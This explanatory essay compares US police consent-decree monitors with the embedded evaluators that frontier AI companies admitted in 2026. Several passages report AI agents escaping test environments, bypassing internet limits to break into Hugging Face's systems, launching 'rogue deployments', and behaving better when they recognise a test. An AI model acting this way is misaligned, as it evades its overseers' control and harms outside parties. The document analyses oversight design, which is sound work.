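# What police monitorships teach about outside oversight of frontier AI developers

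## What is a police monitor, and where does its power come from?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, began to let outside evaluators work inside them. Outsiders have worked inside American police departments for almost thirty years, most of them on a court's authority. That history offers evidence on what outsiders get to see, what their work costs, how independent they stay and how much reform lasts after they leave, though it is uncertain how far this evidence applies to AI companies.

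A police monitor is a person, or more often a team, who checks whether a police department is making the reforms its city has agreed to make. The agreement is usually a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The monitor reports to the court and the parties, and the city pays for the work. Lawyers call this arrangement a monitorship. Few people could do the job alone. *Monitoring Law Enforcement Consent Decrees*, a toolkit for new monitors by Barge, Friedman and McGough, describes teams of lawyers, former police officers, statisticians and people who know the city's neighbourhoods. Barge used to monitor the Cleveland police, so the toolkit gives an insider's view.

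### The 1994 statute

In 1991 a video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist, caused a national outcry. An independent commission traced the beating to institutional failures in the department, and the officers' acquittal on state charges in 1992 set off riots. Congress held hearings and in 1994 gave the Attorney General the power to sue police departments, as *The Civil Rights Division's Pattern and Practice Police Reform Work* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2017) recounts. Until then the federal government could prosecute individual officers but had no general means of suing the departments that trained and supervised them.

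The law is now section 12601 of title 34 of the U.S. Code (2023), though many lawyers still know it by its old number, 14141. Its first part, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Misconduct Statute 42 U.S.C. § 14141*, bars governmental authorities from engaging in "a pattern or practice of conduct by law enforcement officers" that deprives people of rights under the Constitution or federal law. One unlawful shooting does not make a pattern. The second part allows an Attorney General with "reasonable cause to believe" that such a pattern exists to sue for "equitable and declaratory relief", which means orders to change conduct and formal rulings on what the law requires, but not money damages. Residents cannot sue under the section and have to rely on other civil-rights laws.

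Neither part mentions a monitor. Monitors grew out of how the Justice Department settles these suits, known as pattern-or-practice cases, and what a federal judge can order once both sides have agreed. A monitor therefore has only the authority that a particular decree and the court supervising it provide.

### From investigation to release

Lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division begin a case by reading complaints, lawsuits and press reports and making confidential preliminary inquiries. They had made hundreds of these inquiries by 2017. The head of the division then decides whether to open a formal investigation. The country has more than 18,000 police agencies, so the division turns down far more candidates than it takes, and it favours cases whose lessons might spread to other departments. It considers departments of any size and has worked with forces of six officers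 and of 17,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *How Department of Justice Civil Rights Division Conducts Pattern-or-Practice Investigations*.

Investigators ride along with patrols, interview officers and commanders, watch body-camera footage, read policies and incident reports, and meet residents. If they find reasonable cause to believe a pattern exists, the Justice Department publishes its findings in a letter or report. At that point, no judge has tested the evidence, and a police agency that settles does not have to admit wrongdoing, as PBS notes in *Inside 20 Years of Federal Police Probes*.

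Police unions and associations object to this. In *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees*, the Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC, 2026) argues that the Justice Department has avoided having to prove its cases by relying on its own investigations. It wants a law that would make the department prove each alleged pattern of misconduct by a preponderance of the evidence. PORAC is an interested party, but its description is mostly right, since trials are rare. A city that disputes the findings can still refuse to sign a consent decree and contest the case in court. In one case that did go to trial, the Justice Department sued the town of Colorado City, Arizona, in 2012, won a jury verdict in 2016 and obtained an injunction in 2017.

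Most cities negotiate, and the two sides draft a decree in numbered paragraphs (Cleveland's has more than 400) covering matters such as the use of force, stops and searches, supervision and discipline. The New Orleans decree required the department to investigate every use of force, send a dedicated team to the serious ones and set up a board to review certain incidents. Baltimore's required the police to collect better data on stops and analyse them for signs of discrimination. The judge must then approve the text. *Civil Settlement Agreements and Consent Decrees Involving State and Local Governmental Entities* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023) sets out the Supreme Court precedent, under which a decree must resolve a dispute within the court's jurisdiction, stay within the general scope of the case and further the aims of the law behind the suit.

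Next, the parties usually publish a request for proposals for a monitor, interview candidates and try to agree on one name to recommend to the judge, who makes the appointment. The monitor's first large task is to write a monitoring plan, which sets out what the police department must finish by when and how the monitor will check it. The work then follows a repeating cycle. The department drafts a policy, the monitor and the Justice Department review it, and officers train on it. The monitor audits a sample of cases to see whether officers follow the policy, and files a public report with the court. The judge holds hearings at which the parties and the monitor answer questions about progress.

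The judge releases a department after finding that it has met the decree's requirements and kept to them for a set period, often one or two years. Decrees usually require "full and effective compliance", but in practice the standard is less than perfection and is commonly called substantial compliance. A judge can also release a department from one section of a decree at a time. In October 2026, Judge James Bredar praised the Baltimore police but kept them under supervision because they were short of officers and their disciplinary system needed an overhaul, as Mann (2026) reported in *Officer shortage, backlog of misconduct cases holding up Baltimore Police consent decree*.

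The whole process takes years. *DOJ Pattern or Practice Investigations* (WRRB, 2023), a brief from a research bureau in Worcester, Massachusetts, reports an average of 26 months from the opening of an investigation to the findings, and another 15 months to an agreement. Cases that had closed took another 62 months from agreement to closure. That figure excludes agreements still running at the time, so it understates how long a monitorship tends to last.

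### What a monitor may do

The monitor's main job is to design and carry out audits and report whether the department complies with the decree "across time, incidents, cases, and officers," as Barge and colleagues put it. The monitor also advises. If a draft policy on force leaves out something the decree requires, the monitor should point this out before officers are trained on it. Monitoring teams sometimes also suggest wording for manuals or help decide which data fields a new computer system should hold. When the city and the Justice Department disagree about what a paragraph of the decree means, the monitor tries to mediate before either side goes to the judge.

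Advising a department is in tension with assessing it. A monitor who writes the department's policy will later have to judge that policy, and the department may never learn to write its own. Barge and colleagues leave the balance to the monitor's judgement, which is honest but gives a new monitor little guidance.

A monitor does not run the police department, and many decrees expressly forbid it from doing so. The chief still decides where officers go, whom to hire or fire, and how to discipline a particular officer, though the monitor may review disciplinary decisions afterwards. The monitor also cannot add requirements to the decree. A monitor with months of access to a department will notice faults that the decree does not cover and may propose work on them, but the city can decline any work the decree does not call for.

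This restraint has a practical reason as well as a legal one. When the decree ends, a department that has been taking orders from a monitor may have nobody able to keep the reforms going.

### The judge behind the monitor

The Baltimore decree describes the monitor as an agent of the court, subject to its supervision and orders. Under other decrees, too, the monitor works for the judge, not for the city or the Justice Department. Judges want this help because they have hundreds of other cases and seldom know how to evaluate a training curriculum or a records system.

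A city that ignores its monitor's advice violates a federal court order only if the decree requires what the monitor advised. In that case, the other side can ask the judge to enforce the decree. The judge may order specific remedies or hold the city or its officials in contempt, a finding of disobedience that can lead to fines and further orders. In Maricopa County, Arizona, where the sheriff's office had been under an injunction since 2013, the judge made findings of contempt and issued a second, supplemental injunction in 2016.

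A judge can go further than contempt and appoint a receiver, an official who takes over all or part of an institution from its managers. Judges have done this to prisons and jails but have been very reluctant to do it to police departments. A judge came close in Oakland, California, after the plaintiffs asked for a receiver in 2012. The judge instead ordered the appointment of a compliance director, who could give the department orders on matters the settlement covered, a power that ordinary monitors lack.

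Neither the parties nor the monitor can end a consent decree if the judge wants to keep it open. According to PORAC's account of Cleveland, the city and the Justice Department jointly asked to end their decree in February 2026, and the judge held up the request. PORAC's complaint that "Monitors decide when the consent decree ends — if ever" is therefore wrong as a statement of law, though how much of the judge's power passes to the monitor in practice is disputed.

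The complaint is more accurate about daily life under a decree. Barge and colleagues acknowledge that busy judges often rely on the monitor as their main contact with the department, and that the monitor's view of compliance "typically carries great weight". Decrees are often vague about what counts as compliance, so the monitor has to decide. The monitor may also speak to the judge alone, which Barge and colleagues recommend when the monitor thinks the judge has the facts wrong. A judge can overrule the monitor's assessment, though not dictate it beforehand, and a city can take its objections to court. But objecting takes time and uses up goodwill, and a city that hopes for early release from the decree has reason to avoid it. The monitor therefore has considerable influence without the power to give orders, but that influence depends entirely on a judge who is willing to act.

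### Other routes to outside oversight

The standard form of police monitorship is the federal consent decree, and Pittsburgh's was the first. In January 1997, after investigating for nearly a year, the Justice Department found a pattern of excessive force, false arrests and improper searches by the city's police, which it blamed on weak discipline and supervision. The decree, a court-ordered agreement that provided for an independent monitor, took effect that April and lasted until September 2002, and some monitoring continued until 2005.

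Some cities settle out of court. No judge signs such an agreement, so if the city breaks it, the Justice Department has to file a new lawsuit for breach of contract. Under a decree, the department can go straight to the judge with a motion for contempt. A monitor under an out-of-court agreement reports on promises that no court is yet supervising. PBS found that some early agreements amounted to little more than a handshake, with no follow-up. Newer ones can be more demanding. In October 2026, the small city of Lexington, Mississippi, accepted a three-year agreement that bars its police from setting quotas for stops or arrests and from jailing people over unpaid fines without first checking whether they can pay. ABC News reported in *DOJ reaches settlement with Mississippi police department* (2026) that the city can leave early, or stay longer, depending on when it and the Justice Department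 agree that it has complied. In Cleveland, agreement between the city and the Justice Department was not enough to end oversight.

The Justice Department's guidance favours a decree over an out-of-court agreement where violations are egregious or ongoing, where reform will outlast the officials who sign, or where the city has shown too little commitment, all of which are reasons not to rely on a promise alone.

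Chicago's decree came from a state lawsuit. Federal investigators reported a pattern of excessive force there in January 2017, but the incoming administration did not pursue a decree, and the Illinois attorney general sued the city instead. A federal judge approved the decree in 2019 and appointed a monitor. It was still in force in October 2026, by which time the city had reached preliminary compliance with 99% of the obligations then open to monitoring, according to Police1's *Chicago PD reaches preliminary compliance milestone with consent decree* (2026). Preliminary compliance broadly means having acceptable policies on paper.

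Private citizens can also get a monitor by suing. Oakland's oversight began in 2003 after a brutality scandal, as KQED reports in *'A New Beginning:' Oakland Police to Exit Federal Oversight After 23 Years* (2026). It was part of the settlement of a civil-rights suit by people who accused the police of abusing them. It ended in September 2026 and was the longest such oversight in the country's history, according to ABC News' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026). The Maricopa case also began as a private suit, which the Justice Department joined in 2015. A change of government in Washington does not remove private plaintiffs from a case.

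### How many there are

In January 2017, the U.S. Department of Justice counted 69 formal investigations and 40 reform agreements since Pittsburgh, 18 of which were still open. The latest running total, published by WRRB in January 2023, is 78 investigations, 59 sets of findings and 43 agreements. The numbers vary by president. George W. Bush's administration opened 21 investigations and began 11 agreements, while Barack Obama's began 24 of each.

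At least three agreements have followed, two in Orange County, California, in 2025 (one with the sheriff and one with the district attorney) and the one in Lexington, bringing the total to about 46. This total excludes the decrees that Louisville and Minneapolis negotiated with the Justice Department, because the department withdrew from both in 2025 before a judge had approved either. The withdrawals were part of a wider federal retreat that Bloomberg Law describes in *Civil Rights Group Probes Depleted DOJ Oversight of Local Police* (2026).

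About ten police agencies remained under federal agreements or orders in late 2026. In August, the U.S. Department of Justice's public case list, *Special Litigation Section Cases and Matters*, still showed ten police agencies and the Orange County district attorney under "Enforcement". One of the ten was New Orleans, whose decree had ended the previous November, so the list was out of date and the true figure may be lower. Removing New Orleans and adding Lexington gives ten again. Eight of these are court-supervised settlements: Baltimore, Cleveland, Ferguson, Newark, Portland, Puerto Rico, the US Virgin Islands and the Los Angeles County sheriff's stations in the Antelope Valley. Maricopa is under an injunction that followed a trial, and Lexington has an out-of-court agreement. The count excludes Chicago, which is a state case.

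### The 2021 rules for monitors

In November 2018 the Attorney General made decrees and monitors harder to approve. Merrick Garland, Attorney General under Joe Biden, lifted those limits in April 2021. By then monitors had critics on all sides, and Garland asked Vanita Gupta, the Associate Attorney General, to review how they worked. Her office held more than fifty listening sessions with monitors, police chiefs, city officials, civil-rights advocates and academics. The U.S. Department of Justice's resulting *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements* (2021) took effect on 13 September and set out 19 actions under five principles.

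The first principle concerned cost and conflicts of interest. Decrees should cap a monitor's annual fees and encourage reduced rates, and nobody should be the lead monitor in one city while working on a monitoring team in another. Gupta wanted to dispel the perception that monitoring had become "a cottage industry".

Under the second, accountability, the public gets a say in choosing the monitor. The monitor serves a term of two or three years and stays on only if the judge reappoints them after hearing from the parties and the public. The monitor's plans, methods and bills become public.

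The third was consistency. Police departments had complained that different monitors held them to different standards, so the Justice Department committed to producing a guide to good practice, shared assessment tools, an orientation course for judges and a starter kit for new monitors. The department's Bureau of Justice Assistance funded a similar toolkit by Barge and colleagues.

The fourth called for monitors to keep in steady contact with residents, generally through a dedicated liaison on the team, and to publicise a department's successes as promptly as its failures. The last, on speed, called for every new decree to provide for a hearing within five years at which the city can argue for release, to let the court drop sections that the department has mastered, and to shift monitoring to the city's own staff over time.

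Most of this still stands. The Justice Department added the rules to its Justice Manual, the handbook for its lawyers, in January 2023, and they were still there in June 2026 as rules for keeping monitors "independent, highly qualified, and free of conflicts of interest". The Manual includes four of the five principles, but not the one on consistency. Department lawyers who want to depart from the rules in a police case are normally expected to refer the matter to senior leadership. However, the rules are internal guidance, and a city cannot enforce them in court.

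The recommendations also apply to very few cases. Gupta limited them to future cases because the parties had negotiated the existing decrees and a judge had approved them. Every court-supervised police case on the August 2026 list began before September 2021. The one new police decree to take effect after that date, for the narcotics bureau in Springfield, Massachusetts, has already closed. The older cases have a fee cap, a fixed term or a five-year hearing only where the parties or the judge included one.

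## What do outside evaluators inside AI companies do today?

Outside evaluators work inside AI companies under agreements with those companies, not by court appointment. The agreements set who may enter and what they may examine and publish. These terms changed considerably during 2026, mostly after a serious incident at OpenAI that summer.

### Why testing from outside is not enough

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model through an API, the same kind of connection that paying customers' software uses. They send questions and tasks to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. Often the developer has given them only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests reveal little about how the developer itself uses and controls the model.

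This matters more than it used to, because developers now use their strongest models internally, including for parts of their own research. Many of these models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could do damage during this internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the examples of a model that launches itself inside the company without permission and one that tampers with its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's practices, such as whether it monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. An evaluator with only API access cannot see these practices. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

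In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models bypassed the limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Apollo, a research group that tests models for deception, argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught this. Apollo wants to do embedded work, so it has an interest in the argument, but the timing supports it. The break-in happened during development, before a final checkpoint would be tested.

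### The first visits

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, made the first attempt to work from inside. In March 2026 one of its staff, David Rein, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the monitoring and security systems that Anthropic uses to watch its agents. He had what METR (2026) calls "substantial access" to internal systems and information, and Anthropic's staff answered questions throughout. Rein found weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed some of them. METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model.

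Few people saw Rein's full 26-page report. It went to Anthropic, and some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version. The public got a short notice in March and more detailed findings in May.

Those findings appeared in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came from a separate exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers), and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet make one that would reliably survive attempts to stop it.

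Under the terms METR disclosed, no company could veto the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without public notice. Companies could remove unpublished information about themselves, and METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment.

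In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on AI doing AI research in an Anthropic risk report, and wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, given its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions.

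The next embedded assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the company's agents had done. According to Charnock and colleagues, only a few evaluators took part, and they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to hand a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR published an account of the investigation, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate on 30 September.

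### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier developer to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on 12 September by promising employee-like access for independent evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

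Some employees see more than others. Charnock and colleagues take the phrase to mean the access of staff who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers, who work to make models behave as intended. This standard is demanding because these people can usually open internal systems and ask colleagues questions without arranging it first.

Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, rejected the comparison on 16 September, arguing that METR had too few staff for the job, that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR had over it, and that METR was too close to the people it would be checking. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those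 employees. Gyges also wrote that the plan looked like an attempt to evade oversight, but these facts are not enough to support that claim. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic had made the commitment alone and could change it without anyone else's consent.

On 18 September, more than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to have full editorial control over their reports and to be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. They said no frontier company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. They also asked each company to take in several organisations with different expertise and to let them say where they disagreed.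 Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, welcomed the pledges but cautioned that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in the companies' decisions.

The companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", in the words of Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That wording commits them to less than the two chief executives offered, because a company could partner with an evaluator and still let it test models only from outside.

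### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, less than three weeks after Altman's pledge, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) recounts the allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the three had taken part in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

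The researchers denied the allegation in an open letter on 8 October. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they believed OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. They also worried that the company might retreat from a recent safety commitment. In the letter, they wrote that talk about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

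OpenAI said it had investigated and found that the three had mishandled sensitive information, which it called a "significant breach of trust". It denied that the decision was related to their raising safety concerns and said it had not abandoned its commitment.

According to Korbak, the outside organisation was METR. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reported Korbak's recollection that the stated problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and Korbak's reply that talking to METR was the job. The public statements do not settle who is right. The three may have broken a confidentiality rule that was a poor fit for people whose work involved outside evaluators. Either way, employees who deal with an evaluator now have a reason to be careful about what they say.

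### Anthropic lets METR in

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a six-person METR team employee-like access. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic said that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore see that material on the public's behalf and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. They should know how tests of models go wrong and hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

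The weakness of this bargain showed within weeks. On 5 November METR published a review of what Anthropic had written in its August risk report about the dangers of automated AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its own conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and how important it was, but readers cannot check that evidence for themselves.

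The redactions were a real loss, but the review was still useful. It covered Anthropic's use of AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the review raised concern about how close the leading companies are to recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI builds more powerful AI without human help. Some people in the field called for new regulation. Without METR's access, the public would have had only Anthropic's own account.

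### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI, too, had let evaluators back in before it announced a full programme. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its internal agents. METR reported on 22 October that they had found new vulnerabilities.

The programme followed on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Depending on the assessment, they may receive checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to the researchers and engineers responsible. The four agreements differ a good deal.

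*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan to send six people to OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them by examining whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred while the models worked inside OpenAI, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports, each with its methods, conclusions and limitations.

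OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from those reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo posted these terms online, and they also appear in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary by a blogger who follows the industry closely.

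Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a shorter and narrower task. Its staff have six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI runs on its own models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was for. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions:

- Transluce gets access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, along with selected tests, many transcripts of past training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI makes its case that a model is safe.
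- It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.
- Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.
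- Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models.

The ban on publishing about internal-only models is the most restrictive of these. Evaluators began working inside AI companies largely because of risks from models the public cannot yet use, and Transluce will not be able to discuss those models publicly. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. The two sides intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

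METR plans two assessments. The first looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. METR can sample checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and reports from the monitoring system, and can set its own priorities, but only for that run. The second is a further test of OpenAI's monitoring, on which METR and OpenAI had reached a preliminary agreement.

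Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but their main readers will be OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and that is a fair reading of OpenAI's description. The work may be useful, but helping a company's researchers improve a model is different from reporting on the company to the public.

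### What staff tell an evaluator

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo limits what Apollo can publish from conversations. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that colleagues switched off a monitoring tool for part of a training run. Apollo can publish this only if it confirms the fact independently, from logs for example, or if OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

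There is a reasonable case for such a rule, since employees misremember things and an offhand remark can mislead in print. But the rule also gives OpenAI a say over facts that aren't written down, which evaluators can often learn only by talking to people.

OpenAI also approves in advance a list of employees who may talk to Apollo's evaluators. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be brought in before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. An employee with a concern about the company would still have to raise it with the company's knowledge, and the October dismissals have probably made that harder.

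### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce wrote that the access in its own pilot is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, responded to such criticism by pointing to "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". A spokesperson added that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing capable assessors when nobody was forcing it to. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which he finds plausible, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The critics are right about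 the pledge, because an employee who assesses risks is not limited to a list of approved colleagues.

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that OpenAI had intended, and objected to an "attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo and judged the access insufficient to assess the claims Apollo had come to test. Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

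In its November announcement, OpenAI had offered Apollo "selected" models, checkpoints and data for the first stage. That could mean a great deal or very little, and it is unclear from Chen's reported reply how much access the company intended. If Meinke's description is accurate, part of the assessment cannot succeed, because records from one part of one model's training cannot show whether models attempted subversion while in use inside the company. Apollo could at least complain publicly, since its agreement lets it explain the conditions and limits of its work.

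### What the law requires

No law required either company to let these evaluators in. According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight and offered assessors such as Apollo as the alternative, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. Several laws apply to frontier developers, but the American ones mostly require companies to disclose information about themselves.

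California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and to publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and manage severe risks. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will also have to publish frameworks and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out.

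Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Starting in 2028, auditors will check compliance with the law, which requires each developer to publish a framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. This is narrower than an open-ended search for problems, and a company whose framework promised little could pass.

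Charnock and colleagues note that developers who sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

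The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission's powers would not extend to the stage of development at which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

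## What can a police monitor see, and what happens when it is refused?

A police monitor can start with stronger access rights than the evaluators at OpenAI, because a court order can let the monitor decide what is relevant and require the department to provide it.

### The terms of access

The order covering the Maricopa County Sheriff's Office in Arizona (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 2013) gave the monitor "timely, full and direct access to all personnel, documents, facilities" and related training and meetings that the monitor "reasonably deems necessary". The court later explained that Judge G. Murray Snow took most of the order's wording from a consent order that the two sides had proposed. So although the order is an injunction and not a consent decree, its terms are probably close to those of a negotiated decree.

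The Maricopa monitor may visit and observe without warning, except in an emergency, but should disrupt daily work as little as possible. This right seems broad enough to cover patrol ride-alongs and evidence room inspections, though the clause mentions neither. Albuquerque's decree also allows unannounced visits. Before a formal audit, however, the Maricopa monitor must send both sides the proposed method at least 30 days ahead, and the judge settles any disagreement.

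The monitor can ask for copies of documents and run a separate analysis of the data on traffic stops. The plaintiffs' lawyers have their own right to documents. The office must supply copies "in a timely manner", which leaves room for delay. It may withhold material covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, but it must say so and provide a log describing what it withheld. The judge can then decide whether the privilege claim is justified.

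In return, the monitor must keep non-public information confidential and may comment on the sheriff's conduct only through channels the order allows. The monitor's reports are public except for private or otherwise confidential material. If a report is redacted, the judge and both sides still receive the full version.

The access clause is weaker on conversations with staff. It covers "all personnel", but it sets no rule on whether a commander or the office's lawyer may sit in on an interview, and it gives no specific protection to deputies who speak frankly. Deputies who answer truthfully have some protection because they are doing what the judge has ordered, but they have less where their commanders also control discipline.

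A monitor usually cannot compel anyone to testify either. Judge Robert Brack (2017) noted in *United States of America v. City of Albuquerque* that the city's monitor had no power to subpoena witnesses, take testimony or rule on evidence. A monitor who suspects a lie has to take the matter to the judge.

### Checking a report against the footage

Cleveland's monitoring team used several kinds of record together to review stops and searches. In such a review, the monitor reads the officer's written reason for a stop, then checks whether the body-camera footage supports it. According to the Cleveland Police Monitoring Team's *Eighteenth Semiannual Report* (2026), the written explanation was often insufficient on its own. The team could say with confidence that the stops had followed policy only after it had also viewed the footage.

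A supervisor who approves a report that gives no adequate reason for a stop has missed a flaw in the report, even if the stop was lawful. The team therefore called for more training and closer supervisory review of officers' reports.

A use-of-force file also contains the supervisors' finding on whether the officer followed the force policy, which the monitor can compare with the officer's account and the footage. In Cleveland, the team concluded that when officers broke the policy, their commanders identified the violation and dealt with it appropriately. Access to footage can help a department as well as expose it, because with only the paperwork, the team would have had to criticise lawful stops or take the officers' word that they were lawful.

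All this depends on officers recording the encounter. The *Independent Monitor's 2025 Semiannual Status Report* for Ferguson, Missouri, lists an audit of body-worn and in-car cameras alongside the audit of use of force.

An access clause can't help a monitor see a conversation that nobody filmed. In Chicago, the parties fought over a police department policy that told officers to switch off their cameras before answering safety questions after a shooting. The Illinois attorney general took the dispute to the judge in January 2024, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled on 1 July in its *Order Regarding the Chicago Police Department's Body Worn Cameras Policy* (2024). The order allowed officers to turn the cameras off, according to Chicago Appleseed's *Undermining Transparency & Accountability*, which opposed the decision.

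### Hidden evidence in Maricopa County

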